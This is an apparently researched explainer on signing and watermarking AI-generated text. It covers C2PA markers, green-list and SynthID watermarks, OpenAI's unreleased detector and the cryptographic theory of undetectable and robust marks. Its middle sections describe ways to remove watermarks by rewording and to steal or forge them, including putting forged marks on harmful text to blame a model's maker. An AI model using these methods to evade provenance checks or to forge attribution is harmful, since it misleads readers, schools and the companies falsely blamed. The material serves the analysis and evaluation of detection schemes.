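A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this text, but not who wrote it. A publisher can sign an article that a chatbot wrote, and the signature will still be valid.

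Svilich also wants to use signatures to show that AI companies have copied publishers' work, and he said the proof travels with the text wherever it appears. That depends on how people copy the text. According to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the invisible characters "persist through copy-paste operations". *Watermark Resilience*, by the makers of another invisible marking system, reports that their marks survive copying and pasting in most applications but disappear if software removes non-printing characters. Retyping an article also leaves out any invisible characters. A signature in an AI company's training data would therefore be strong evidence of where the text came from, but its absence would prove very little.

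The invisible characters have also drawn objections from text specialists. Constable and Hadley (2026) wrote in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note to the committee that maintains Unicode, that C2PA uses valid characters in a "non-conformant way", though they accepted that the method is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. Condrey (2026) objected in *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* that the method looks the same to software as attacks that hide malicious instructions in text. If so, security programs have a good reason to delete the characters.

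Condrey, whose company WritersLogic makes a competing proposal, would put the signature in a visible block after the text, as some email programs have done for decades. Condrey lists several weaknesses that remain:

- Anyone can delete the block without leaving a trace.
- Anyone can add a paragraph after the signed part, and readers may think the signature covers it.
- Unless the signature names a particular document, "any document with identical text validates".

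The last of these is replay again. If a signed message says only "I agree", it could be attached to any contract.

The company not.bot sells a visible signature for all kinds of content. It points out that websites remove hidden data but not pixels, and says that a screenshot of signed content "still checks out". Kodathala's results make this plausible. But a check that passes on a screenshot cannot depend on the exact bytes of the original file, so a buyer should ask how much of the visible content it covers.

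not.bot also argues that if people sign everything they publish, unsigned fakes will look suspicious. Critch and Svilich make the same argument. Besides expecting a signature, the audience needs a way of checking it. Encypher publishes free software that verifies standard C2PA manifests, but according to its documentation this software does not read the company's own proprietary markers. A reader who uses it on an article with those markers will see only the ordinary C2PA result.

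## Text watermarks and the first tests of them, 2023 to 2025

Retyping an article leaves out the invisible characters that C2PA and Encypher put in text. A statistical watermark survives retyping because it lies in the choice of words. But its detector may be highly accurate on a long, unedited essay and nearly useless on a short, reworded one.

### How a watermark biases the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather tomorrow will be", a model might give "sunny" 30 per cent, "warm" 30 per cent and "cold" 20 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. After "Barack",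 it gives "Obama" almost all the probability.

A watermark replaces part of the chance in that draw with a hidden rule. The best-known rule comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a paper from the University of Maryland. Before each draw, their software does the following:

1. It calculates a hash from the previous token and, if the operator wants to keep the rule private, a secret key.
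2. It uses the hash to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The same previous token always produces the same split.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.

With a bonus of 2, a typical setting in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, a green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a red one. If "sunny" is green, "warm" is red and the two were equally likely before, the model now picks "sunny" in 88 per cent of the cases where it picks one of them. Putting "Obama" on the red list would lower its probability after "Barack" only from about 99.9 to 99.6 per cent. They also describe a strict version that bans red tokens altogether, which leaves a stronger mark but sometimes forbids "Obama" after "Barack".

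The detector doesn't need the language model. It recalculates the lists for every position in a text, counts the green tokens and works out a score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about gT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gT.

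If half the vocabulary is on the green list, the expected number of green tokens in an ordinary text of 200 tokens, gT, is 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If a text has 128 green tokens, z is 28 divided by 7.1, or about 4. About 3 ordinary texts in 100,000 score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4 as their threshold and detected 98.4 per cent of marked texts of this length.

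If someone rewords the text and only 114 green tokens remain, the score falls to 14 divided by 7.1, or about 2. Roughly one unwatermarked text in 44 scores at least that high. Whether the detector still reports a watermark depends on the false positive rate its operator has chosen.

| False positive rate | z needed | Green tokens needed out of 200 | Human texts flagged per million | Text with 114 green tokens |
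|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | about 112 | 50,000 | Flagged |
| 1% | 2.33 | about 117 | 10,000 | Missed |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | about 122 | 1,000 | Missed |
| 0.003% | 4 | about 128 | 30 | Missed |

A detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate flags 10,000 of every million human texts. If someone added 10,000 watermarked texts to that million and the detector caught them all, half of its alarms would still be wrong.

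The formula that gives a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 treats every token as a separate coin toss, but real writing is repetitive. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains a green token every time the full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting a repeated pair of tokens only once. They saw at most one false alarm in any run of about 500 human texts, which is reassuring, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm the formula's rate.

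### Texts with no room for a mark

A text can be watermarked only where the model has a choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox", which a person and a machine will finish in the same way. Their detector missed texts such as a near-copy of a news story that the model had memorised and a hockey report full of fixed time formats. When they set aside the quarter of the texts with the least variety, it caught all the rest. Their 98.4 per cent detection rate is an average over texts that were easy to mark and some that were almost impossible to mark, so a school that sets factual questions with short answers should expect a lower rate.

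They also tried to remove their own watermark. The attacker had a smaller language model but no key or detector, and replaced words at random places in 200-token texts. Replacing 10 per cent of the words lowered the overall detection score by only 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing 30 per cent lowered it further, but tripled the texts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text.

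That score, known as AUC, averages over every possible threshold, including many that no university would use. It can stay close to 1 while the detection rate at a strict threshold drops a lot. The test therefore shows that the watermark degrades slowly, but not how many edited essays a real detector would catch.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that attackers have access only to models much weaker than the watermarked one, and they exclude rewording by hand from their threat model because it takes too much human effort. They argue that anyone with an equally strong model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, discussed below, makes the same assumption for the same reason. This reasoning is sensible for an attacker who wants to hide the origin of an essay, but it does not apply to spoofing, because a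 forger wants the watermark itself and cannot get it from another company's model, however good that model is.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind began to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that October, described the method, which is called SynthID-Text. It leaves the model's scores for possible next tokens unchanged and changes only how the next token is drawn, using a small knockout tournament among candidates.

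In an illustration by Dathathri and colleagues, the software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A hash of the previous four tokens and a secret key determines three sets of marks, each assigning 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. In the first round, the software compares the candidates in pairs, and the token with the higher mark in the first set advances, with ties broken at random. It then compares the four winners using the second set and the last two using the third, and the final winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments.

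This need not harm the writing. In a single match, both candidates come from the model's own probabilities, and each has the same chance of winning when averaged over all possible keys. The winner is therefore as good as one ordinary draw.

The evidence of a watermark comes from tournaments between two different words. The winner then has a mark of 1 unless both candidates had 0, which happens one time in four. If the candidates are the same word, the winner has a mark of 1 only half the time, like any word in an unmarked text. The detector averages the marks over the whole text and looks for a result above a half. When the model is nearly certain of its next word, the two candidates are almost always identical, so the tournament leaves almost no evidence.

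Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word. The same watermarking method may therefore leave less evidence per sentence in a better model's text.

Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic. It sent equal random shares of users' queries to a watermarked model and an unmarked one, and compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, both within the range of chance. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no preference. On a small model, the watermark increased the time to generate each token by 0.57 per cent.

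This is very good evidence that the mark doesn't make Gemini worse. "Tested on 20 million responses" is easy to misread as evidence that the mark is hard to remove, but nobody in the experiment was trying to remove it. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection separately, mainly on smaller open models that answered requests for simple explanations, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They also describe a detector that may decline to answer. Counting only the texts on which it gives a verdict, it can find 95 per cent of the marked ones at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

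Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind listed three aims for a text watermarking tool, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024): it should not change the quality or meaning of the text, it should be accurate, and it should be cheap to run at scale. He did not list resistance to deliberate attack. The *Nature* paper calls stealing, spoofing and removal continuing weaknesses, says that rewording by another model weakens the mark, and notes that it is hard to force people who run open models on their own computers to watermark anything.

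Outsiders have found the deployed version harder to examine. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, a 2025 paper that tested marks on text, sound, images and video, reports that Gemini gave only a yes or no on whether a text was marked, without a score. The paper therefore used Google's open-source code on a different Google model, Gemma 2. Such a test can find weaknesses in the method, but the number it produces applies to Gemma, not Gemini. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, met a similar problem with Claude, where a published outside test repeatedly missed a watermark that Anthropic said was there.

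### OpenAI's unreleased detector

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had held back a finished watermark for ChatGPT for about a year while its staff argued over whether to release it. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes the Journal's summary of the internal documents, according to which the watermarks were 99.9 per cent effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT".

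The condition in the second half of that sentence matters because z grows with the length of the text. Suppose that 60 per cent of the tokens in a text are green, when chance would give 50. At 100 tokens z is 2, which is weak evidence of a watermark. At 400 tokens it is 4, and at 1,000 it is 6.3, which is overwhelming evidence, although the share of green tokens is the same. Almost any watermark is therefore 99.9 per cent effective on enough text.

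Justin Fisher, a reader of Daily Nous, made the same objection in a comment on the post. He wrote that, for all outsiders could tell, "enough" might mean several books, while students hand in short papers that they may have lightly edited. The report also gave no false positive rate and left unclear whether "effective" meant the share of marked texts that the detector found or the share of all its verdicts that were right, which a teacher would need to know.

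Google DeepMind's announcement of SynthID for text used the same number in a third sense. A drawing in it shows a detector assigning one email a 99.9 per cent probability of being watermarked. That probability applies to a single text and does not measure how often the detector is right across many.

After the Journal's story, OpenAI added its own account to an older blog post, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported. In the updated post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI says the watermark was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing. It was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as translation, rewording by another AI model, and a trick with special characters. OpenAI concludes that the mark is "trivial to circumvention by bad actors".

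OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing its tool. Even a low false positive rate leads to many wrong accusations over a large volume of text, and the company thought a detector could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. The Journal also reported a commercial reason. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, though OpenAI's polling also found that people favoured releasing such a tool by four to one.

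OpenAI's two statements about its detector are consistent. The detector could be both 99.9 per cent effective on long, untouched ChatGPT output and trivial for anyone to evade. The press put the first statement in its headlines, and anyone who read only the headlines would have badly overestimated the detector.

### What preparation buys an attacker

Until 2024, the attacker in most tests of text watermarks had one marked text and tried to reword it. Researchers usually concluded that rewording could remove the watermark from short texts but not from long ones. Kirchenbauer and his co-authors reached the same conclusion in their follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). The study compared several ways of choosing the green list and recommended SelfHash, which uses several tokens at a time. Researchers also regarded SelfHash as safe from forgery.

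Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, studied an attacker who prepares in advance. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows everything but the key. The attacker can query the watermarked model as any customer could and has a separate, unwatermarked model, but has no access to the detector. Jovanović and colleagues collected about 30,000 responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and used them to estimate what the secret rule favoured. They only had to do this once and could then reuse the estimate for any number of texts.

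All their tests used a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. The table gives their results for SelfHash on two sizes of Meta's Llama model.

| What the attacker tried | Preparation | Typical length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with a rewording program | None | about 900 tokens after rewording | 0–3% |
| Removal with ChatGPT | None | long texts, as above | 16–20% |
| Removal with five rounds of rewording | None | long texts, as above | 12–32% |
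| Removal with the same rewording program | 30,000 responses | about 900 tokens after rewording | 76–90% |
| Spoofing with a small open model | 30,000 responses | about 450 tokens | 80–86% |

*Success counts only texts that also passed a check on their quality or their faithfulness to the original.*

The first and fourth rows concern the same watermark, texts and rewording program. A vendor who had run only the first test could truthfully have said that the mark survived at least 97 per cent of removal attempts. After preparation costing less than $50, the mark survived between 10 and 24 per cent of attempts.

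A watermark whose rule depends on many preceding tokens is harder to steal, because the attacker sees each combination less often, but easier to remove, because changing one word disturbs the mark on several later ones. Designers had therefore thought they could gain protection from one attack by giving up some protection from the other. Jovanović and colleagues found that schemes that had given up secrecy to resist removal lost that resistance as well, because an attacker who knows roughly what the rule favours can avoid it as easily as imitate it. Plain rewording removed the mark from the variant hardest to forge 71 to 92 per cent of the time.

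Forging a mark, known as spoofing, is arguably worse than removing one. Removal leaves a text unmarked, like most text, but a forged mark falsely attributes the text to a model. Jovanović and colleagues put forged marks on harmful texts of a kind that the watermarked model refused to write, which would let somebody blame the model's maker for them. If a company put customer numbers in its marks, a forger could incriminate a particular customer.

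Jovanović and colleagues attacked copies of open models to which they had added watermarks, not a commercial service. In early 2024 they knew of no company that had put a text watermark into use. A real service might notice the attack's 30,000 queries or change its keys, though they could still forge the mark when they tried a version with several keys. Their attacker also had no detector. According to the study, an attacker who could check each attempt and keep the best of five would succeed almost every time. This is the main argument for keeping detectors private, but doing so prevents the public from checking anything for itself.

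### Attackers who know the design, 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly refined the description of the attacker. *MarkSec* (2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker can do and treats spoofing separately from removal, since a forger usually has to steal part of the watermarking rule first. *DITTO* (2025) focuses on forgery, which it says earlier researchers had treated as a by-product of stealing the rule.

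*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) gives its attacker marked text, ordinary text on the same subjects, a language model and the published description of the watermark, but not the key or the detector. It says that assuming the attacker knows the design is "not a pessimistic assumption", which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. It measures forgery at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, at which one ordinary text in 20 passes as marked without any forgery. Its success rates therefore can't be compared with those from Jovanović and colleagues, who used a false positive rate at least fifty times lower.

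How much an attacker gains from knowing the scheme also depends on how much they are willing to change the text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) compares three kinds of attacker: one with no access to the detector, one who can get yes-or-no answers from it, and one who knows its workings. The informed attackers did better only when they had to leave the text nearly unchanged. When heavy changes were acceptable, plain rewording without any access was more effective. Knowing the scheme therefore helps someone who must keep a contract close to its original wording more than someone who only needs the gist of an essay.

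The study also tested a defence that adds a second, private check for tampering to the public detector. Attackers who didn't know about this check often failed it. Once they took it into account, they usually passed, which raised their overall success. Testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it therefore overstates how well it works.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) includes these conditions in its definition of robustness, which is based on a game between the provider and an attacker, like the one cryptographers use for signatures. A watermark can be called robust only against a named attack and at a named false positive rate. To qualify, the attacker's chance of evading the detector while keeping the text above a named level of quality must stay below a stated limit. However, the main tests use a weak attacker, who sees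 only the released text and cannot query the model or the detector.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) shows how much the false positive rate alone can do. After a program had reworded its marked texts, the detector found this share of them in the best and the worst of four settings:

| | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
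| Best setting | 73.4% | 91.6% |
| Worst setting | 31.4% | 57.2% |

A press release could accurately quote either 92 per cent or 31 per cent from the same table. The spoofing test used 200 forged texts, and the paper describes the result as evidence "only against this count-based spoofing attack". It also states that it did not test attacks designed for its own scheme, a kind of limitation that few vendors disclose so plainly.

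### Marks for ordinary use

Designers respond that they never meant to stop determined attackers. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries. The company says the watermark still works after cropping, a few word changes or mild paraphrasing, but that detection confidence can fall greatly after a thorough rewrite or a translation. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the American think tank Brookings, says a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most of the output of popular models. It says watermarks will probably be of limited use where the stakes are high.

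A reader of Daily Nous who had taught for 15 years compared watermarks to speed limits, which slow most traffic even though some drivers will always ignore them. In his experience, most students who cheat don't bother to hide it, so even a mark that is easy to remove would catch or deter many of them. Nate Sharadin replied there that asking another capable model to paraphrase takes hardly any effort, and that a company's detector can at best identify text written by its own model. Both may be right, since laboratory tests can't show how many students would take the extra step of paraphrasing.

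The reply is reasonable on removal. If a school can use a watermark to catch 60 per cent of the people who paste in a chatbot's answer, it is better off than with no watermark, provided nobody treats an unmarked essay as proof of honest work.

The argument that a watermark was designed for ordinary use is much weaker for false positives and forgery, because the people harmed by them are not trying to evade anything. A student whose own essay scores above the threshold is wrongly flagged whatever use the designers had in mind. A detector for ordinary use therefore needs a very low false positive rate, which makes it miss more reworded texts, such as the one with 114 green tokens. Since 2023 some researchers have sought stronger guarantees in theorems about which edits a watermark must survive, but these theorems also hold only for the edits they name.

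## What has been proved about watermarks, 2023 to 2026

The theorems proved about watermarks since 2023 assume different attackers, so results that seem to contradict one another can all be true. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) showed how to mark text so that nobody without the secret key can tell it from unmarked text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presented a mark that also survives random changes to a large part of the text. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under its assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the content worse. A vendor could therefore accurately call a product "provably secure" based on one theorem even though another shows that an attacker can defeat it.

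### Undetectable, robust and unforgeable

The definition of an undetectable watermark, like that of an unforgeable signature, describes a game. A tester may send any prompts to the original model and to a second model, which is either another copy of the original or the watermarked version. The tester may choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can identify the second model noticeably more often than by guessing.

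Undetectability is mainly a guarantee of quality. If the watermark made the model worse at anything a computer can measure in reasonable time, a tester could use that measurement to tell the watermarked model from the original. A proof of undetectability therefore covers far more than Google DeepMind's experiment with 20 million Gemini responses, which compared only users' ratings. Some designers prove a weaker property, distortion-freeness, which covers a single response. A distortion-free model might still favour the same opening word in every response, and a user who saw many of them would notice. Even undetectability holds only against testers with limited computing time. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking research, notes that nobody can hide a watermark from a tester with unlimited time.

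Christ and colleagues require two more properties. A scheme is sound if the detector has a negligible chance of flagging any given text written independently of the key. Soundness needs no assumption about the writing, because the probability comes from the random choice of the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula for false alarms, by contrast, assumes that words behave like coin tosses, which is not true of real writing. A scheme is complete if the detector finds the mark in every response that involved enough random choice.

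Robustness extends completeness to altered text, and every proof of robustness has to state which changes it covers. Unforgeability, as Christ and Gunn define it, means that no user with realistic computing time can produce text that a public checking procedure attributes to the model unless the model wrote it.

### Hiding a mark in random choices

Christ and colleagues treat text as a string of bits that the model chooses one at a time. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 70 per cent chance of being 1. Ordinary software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most 0.7. The watermarking software does the same but calculates u from a secret key. Anyone without the key still sees 1s in 70 per cent of such cases. The detector uses the key to recalculate each u and finds that low values tend to go with 1s and high values with 0s.

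For each bit, the detector adds ln(1/u) to a score if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The score averages 1 per bit in unmarked text and 1 + 0.69H in marked text, where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it was.

| Chance of the likelier bit | Entropy H | Average score in marked text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.06 |

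The software must not reuse the same numbers in different responses, or a tester could spot the repetition. It therefore generates the opening of each response with ordinary randomness. Once the opening contains enough random choices that no other response is likely to share it, the software calculates all the later numbers from the opening and the key. The detector tries every possible opening. The randomness it needs to find the watermark grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long needs only twice as much randomness and will usually contain about four times as much.

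The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof covers very few edits. The watermark survives cropping if an unbroken stretch of text with enough randomness remains, but Christ and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrase and translation might remove it.

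"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" (2023) proves that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable if users can specify how a response begins. Each single token from the watermarked model has to look like a token from the original, so a user can get unmarked text by requesting one token at a time, each time giving the text so far as the beginning of the response. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48. Few students would pay that, but the proof shows that a watermark can be both undetectable and impossible to remove only if there is some limit on what the attacker spends.

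### A code that looks like noise

A watermark needs redundancy to survive scattered edits. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. But redundancy creates patterns, and an undetectable watermark must not have patterns that outsiders can find. Christ and Gunn proposed pseudorandom codes, whose patterns only someone with the key can detect.

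The secret key in their main construction is a list of small groups of positions in a long string of bits. The software chooses the string so that most groups contain an even number of 1s, then uses it in place of the model's random draws. In an unrelated string, about half the groups would have an even number. The detector reports a watermark if clearly more than half the groups do.

If each bit has a probability p of being wrong, a group of t positions comes out even with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^t)/2. With 30 per cent of the bits wrong and groups of three, that is 53.2 per cent. Out of 10,000 groups, about 5,320 would be even, compared with 5,000 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 50, so the detector would almost certainly detect the mark. With groups of ten, the excess shrinks to about 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to detect in a text of ordinary length. But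 larger groups are harder for an attacker to discover by trial, so for a text of a given length the designer has to give up some robustness to hide the mark better.

The hiding depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Somebody picks a string of secret bits and gives out clues. Each clue gives the positions of some of the bits and whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. A computer can find the secret quickly with school algebra if every clue is true, but nobody knows an efficient method for long secrets if some clues are false at random. Christ and Gunn assume either that LPN is hard in a particularly strong sense, or that LPN is hard in the ordinary sense and so is a less established problem, planted XOR. The planted XOR problem is to tell whether somebody has hidden a short odd-or-even relation in otherwise random data.

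| Result | What has to be hard | Edits the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues' undetectable mark | Reversing a one-way function | Cropping, if an unbroken stretch with enough randomness remains |
| Christ and Gunn's robust mark | LPN in its strong form, or LPN and planted XOR | Cropping, random changes to any fixed share of the bits below a half and, if the text repeats few words, random deletion of any fixed share below the whole |
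| Christ and Gunn's unforgeable attribution | The same | None, by design |

A watermark that survives changes to any share of its bits below a half can withstand heavy editing. If each word carries one bit, replacing a word at random changes its bit only half the time, so someone could replace 80 per cent of the words and change about 40 per cent of the bits. But the guarantee requires longer text as the share approaches a half, and it requires the edits to be random. A person who rewrites an essay sentence by sentence also reorders words, and does not choose them at random.

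Christ and Gunn disclose that an earlier version of their paper contained two mistakes. A reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the numbers they had chosen. Their claim of robustness was also incorrect, because they had overlooked that changes to one coded block in a long response could depend on earlier blocks. They fixed both mistakes without changing the main ideas. A computer proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument about blocks but could have accepted the false assumption, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

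### Why an unforgeable mark should be fragile

If a watermark survives rewording, somebody could change a few words of a chatbot's harmless paragraph to make it offensive, and a detector would still attribute it to the chatbot's maker. Christ and Gunn therefore give their scheme two detectors. One uses a secret key and still works after edits, which helps to find plagiarism. The other is public and deliberately reports only passages that the model produced word for word. For this detector, the software digitally signs the text so far as the model writes, and hides the signature in the words that follow.

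A company that sold this scheme could truthfully call it both robust and unforgeable, although neither detector has both properties. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines what is needed to combine the two properties for images. Its theorem assumes a numerical summary of a picture that stays the same under permitted edits, a signature on that summary, and a watermark with enough room for both. The paper's definition of forgery excludes slightly altered copies of genuine pictures, so the designer has to decide which alterations are harmless. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses the same problem for text.

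### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. Nobody with realistic computing power can remove a strong watermark without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is at least as good as another.
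2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good response to any other.

To keep false positives rare, the detector must flag only a small fraction of the essays that would earn a given grade. The attacker starts with a watermarked essay and makes one small change after another, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the starting essay, much as a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer shows its original order. Nothing in the process depends on the secret key, so the detector is no more likely to flag the final essay than one by an unrelated author.

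The attacker needs neither the key nor the detector, and need not know which watermark the company uses. In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds about 45 per cent of the time against a detector with a 10 per cent false positive rate. A fuller version, which assumes the second condition holds for nearly all responses, gives a success rate close to 90 per cent. In experiments on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, the attack brought the average detection result below the usual threshold for a 5 per cent false positive rate, with a slight loss of quality.

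Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not contradict Christ and Gunn's theorem. Christ and Gunn's attacker damages a text at random and leaves part of the coded string intact. Zhang and colleagues' attacker keeps changing the text until it is effectively a different essay, which need not make the same argument. About half of its bits would then match the coded string by chance, and Christ and Gunn's guarantee stops applying at one half. The impossibility theorem also does not rule out undetectability or unforgeability, because its attacker only tries to remove a mark.

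### Replies to the theorem

The second assumption can fail. If a prompt has only one correct answer in one correct format, the attacker has no other good response to switch to. Zhang and colleagues accept this but reply that nobody can watermark such an answer either, since a watermark also needs several good responses to choose from. This reply is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for someone who wants to keep a particular text, such as a leaked memo or a novel, because the paper's definition measures quality only against the prompt. A student can use a different essay that would get the same grade, but a different memo is useless to the person who leaked the first.

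The theorem also does not specify how many changes the attacker needs. That depends on the mixing time, the number of steps until the starting text no longer affects the result. If the mixing time for real essays were billions of steps, the theorem would be true but irrelevant to students. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a direct reply, questions the assumptions about mixing. The experiments do not settle the question, because the attack only had to lower the detector's score and could stop long before the text was fully mixed.

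Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is not very efficient, and that weak watermarks can still keep AI-generated text out of training data or make cheating less convenient. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers, because judging a response is easier than writing one and better models make better judges. This is an unproved opinion, though models have improved greatly since 2023. The theorem is therefore a good answer to a vendor's claim that nobody can ever remove a mark, but not to the claim that a mark is good enough for ordinary use.

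### Attacks on a proved scheme

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the first attacks on pseudorandom codes in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. They examined text and image versions of Christ and Gunn's main construction, which they call the only practical one. In one example, they could detect the supposedly undetectable mark with about 2^22 (four million) operations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

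They also estimated how much work an attacker would need at realistic settings:

- Detecting the image mark takes fewer than 2^46 operations.
- Removing the image mark takes fewer than 2^60.
- Removing the text mark takes at most 2^75, for codes of up to 131,072 bits.

At three billion operations a second, 2^46 operations would take one processor core about six and a half hours, and 2^75 would take some 400,000 years. The text watermark was therefore not trivial to remove with this attack, but it fell far short of the 128 bits of security that people expect of a signature. Reaching 128 bits would require a code of more than 16 million bits, and Wang and colleagues put the longest output of leading language models at 32,768 tokens.

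None of this refutes the proof, which describes what happens as codes grow longer and sets no minimum strength for any particular length. In one of the three attacks, Wang and colleagues also exploited the weak keys that existing versions sometimes generate. They proposed better settings and a safer way to generate keys. Their attacks on undetectability start from a public key for embedding the mark, so a company that kept this key secret would not face them in the same form.

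The image watermark's designers had tested undetectability by training a neural network to recognise marked pictures, which the network failed to do. Wang and colleagues succeeded by studying the mathematics of the code. Schneier observed of ciphers that a designer's own failure to break a scheme is weak evidence that it is secure.

They also ran the text scheme on a real model, DeepSeek, which they believe nobody had done before. At reasonable text quality, the model's choices were so predictable that the scheme's own detector could not find the watermark. They concluded that the text scheme was impractical but that image versions might still work.

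### What later theorems changed

Researchers have since clarified which assumptions a provable watermark needs. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that a robust and undetectable watermark is in effect a pseudorandom code. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) proves that general-purpose tools such as one-way functions or public-key encryption are not enough to build these codes if they are used only as black boxes. A robust undetectable watermark therefore needs a more specific assumption, such as learning parity with noise (LPN), while a fragile one can rest on the safest assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist.

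*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proposes hiding an ordinary code by secretly shuffling its positions and symbols. Christ and Gunn had considered a simpler form of shuffling and warned that it relies on untested conjectures and fails for at least one well-known family of codes. The new construction gives designers an alternative if somebody breaks LPN, but it still needs years of study by other researchers.

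Other work widens the range of edits a watermark can survive. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) defines codes that withstand insertions as well as substitutions and deletions. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) attaches the mark to the meaning of the output, so it should survive paraphrase and other changes that preserve the meaning. It would not stop Zhang and colleagues' attacker, who is willing to change the meaning.

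*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) points out that the code in one image watermark tolerates any changes up to a certain number of bits, but the watermark itself is robust only to changes that are independent of one another. Cropping or redrawing part of a picture does not meet that condition, because it alters many neighbouring pixels together.

A third group of theorems assumes that the attacker can query a detector. The attacker learns something from every answer, and *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* shows that the underlying code must then meet a stricter definition. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) includes adaptive robustness in its definition of pseudorandom codes, and notes that researchers have built such codes by assuming a strong form of LPN. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries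 with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who query an image watermark's detector in batches. These definitions suit a public detector much better than the 2023 ones.

*Reject and Report* (2026) presents an image watermark designed to make forgeries evident. The paper proves that the mark is undetectable, even to someone who chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier images, provided that the encryption and random number generator inside it are secure. Both are ordinary components, so a specialist can check this assumption more easily than a new conjecture about codes.

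### Four checks on a "provably secure" watermark

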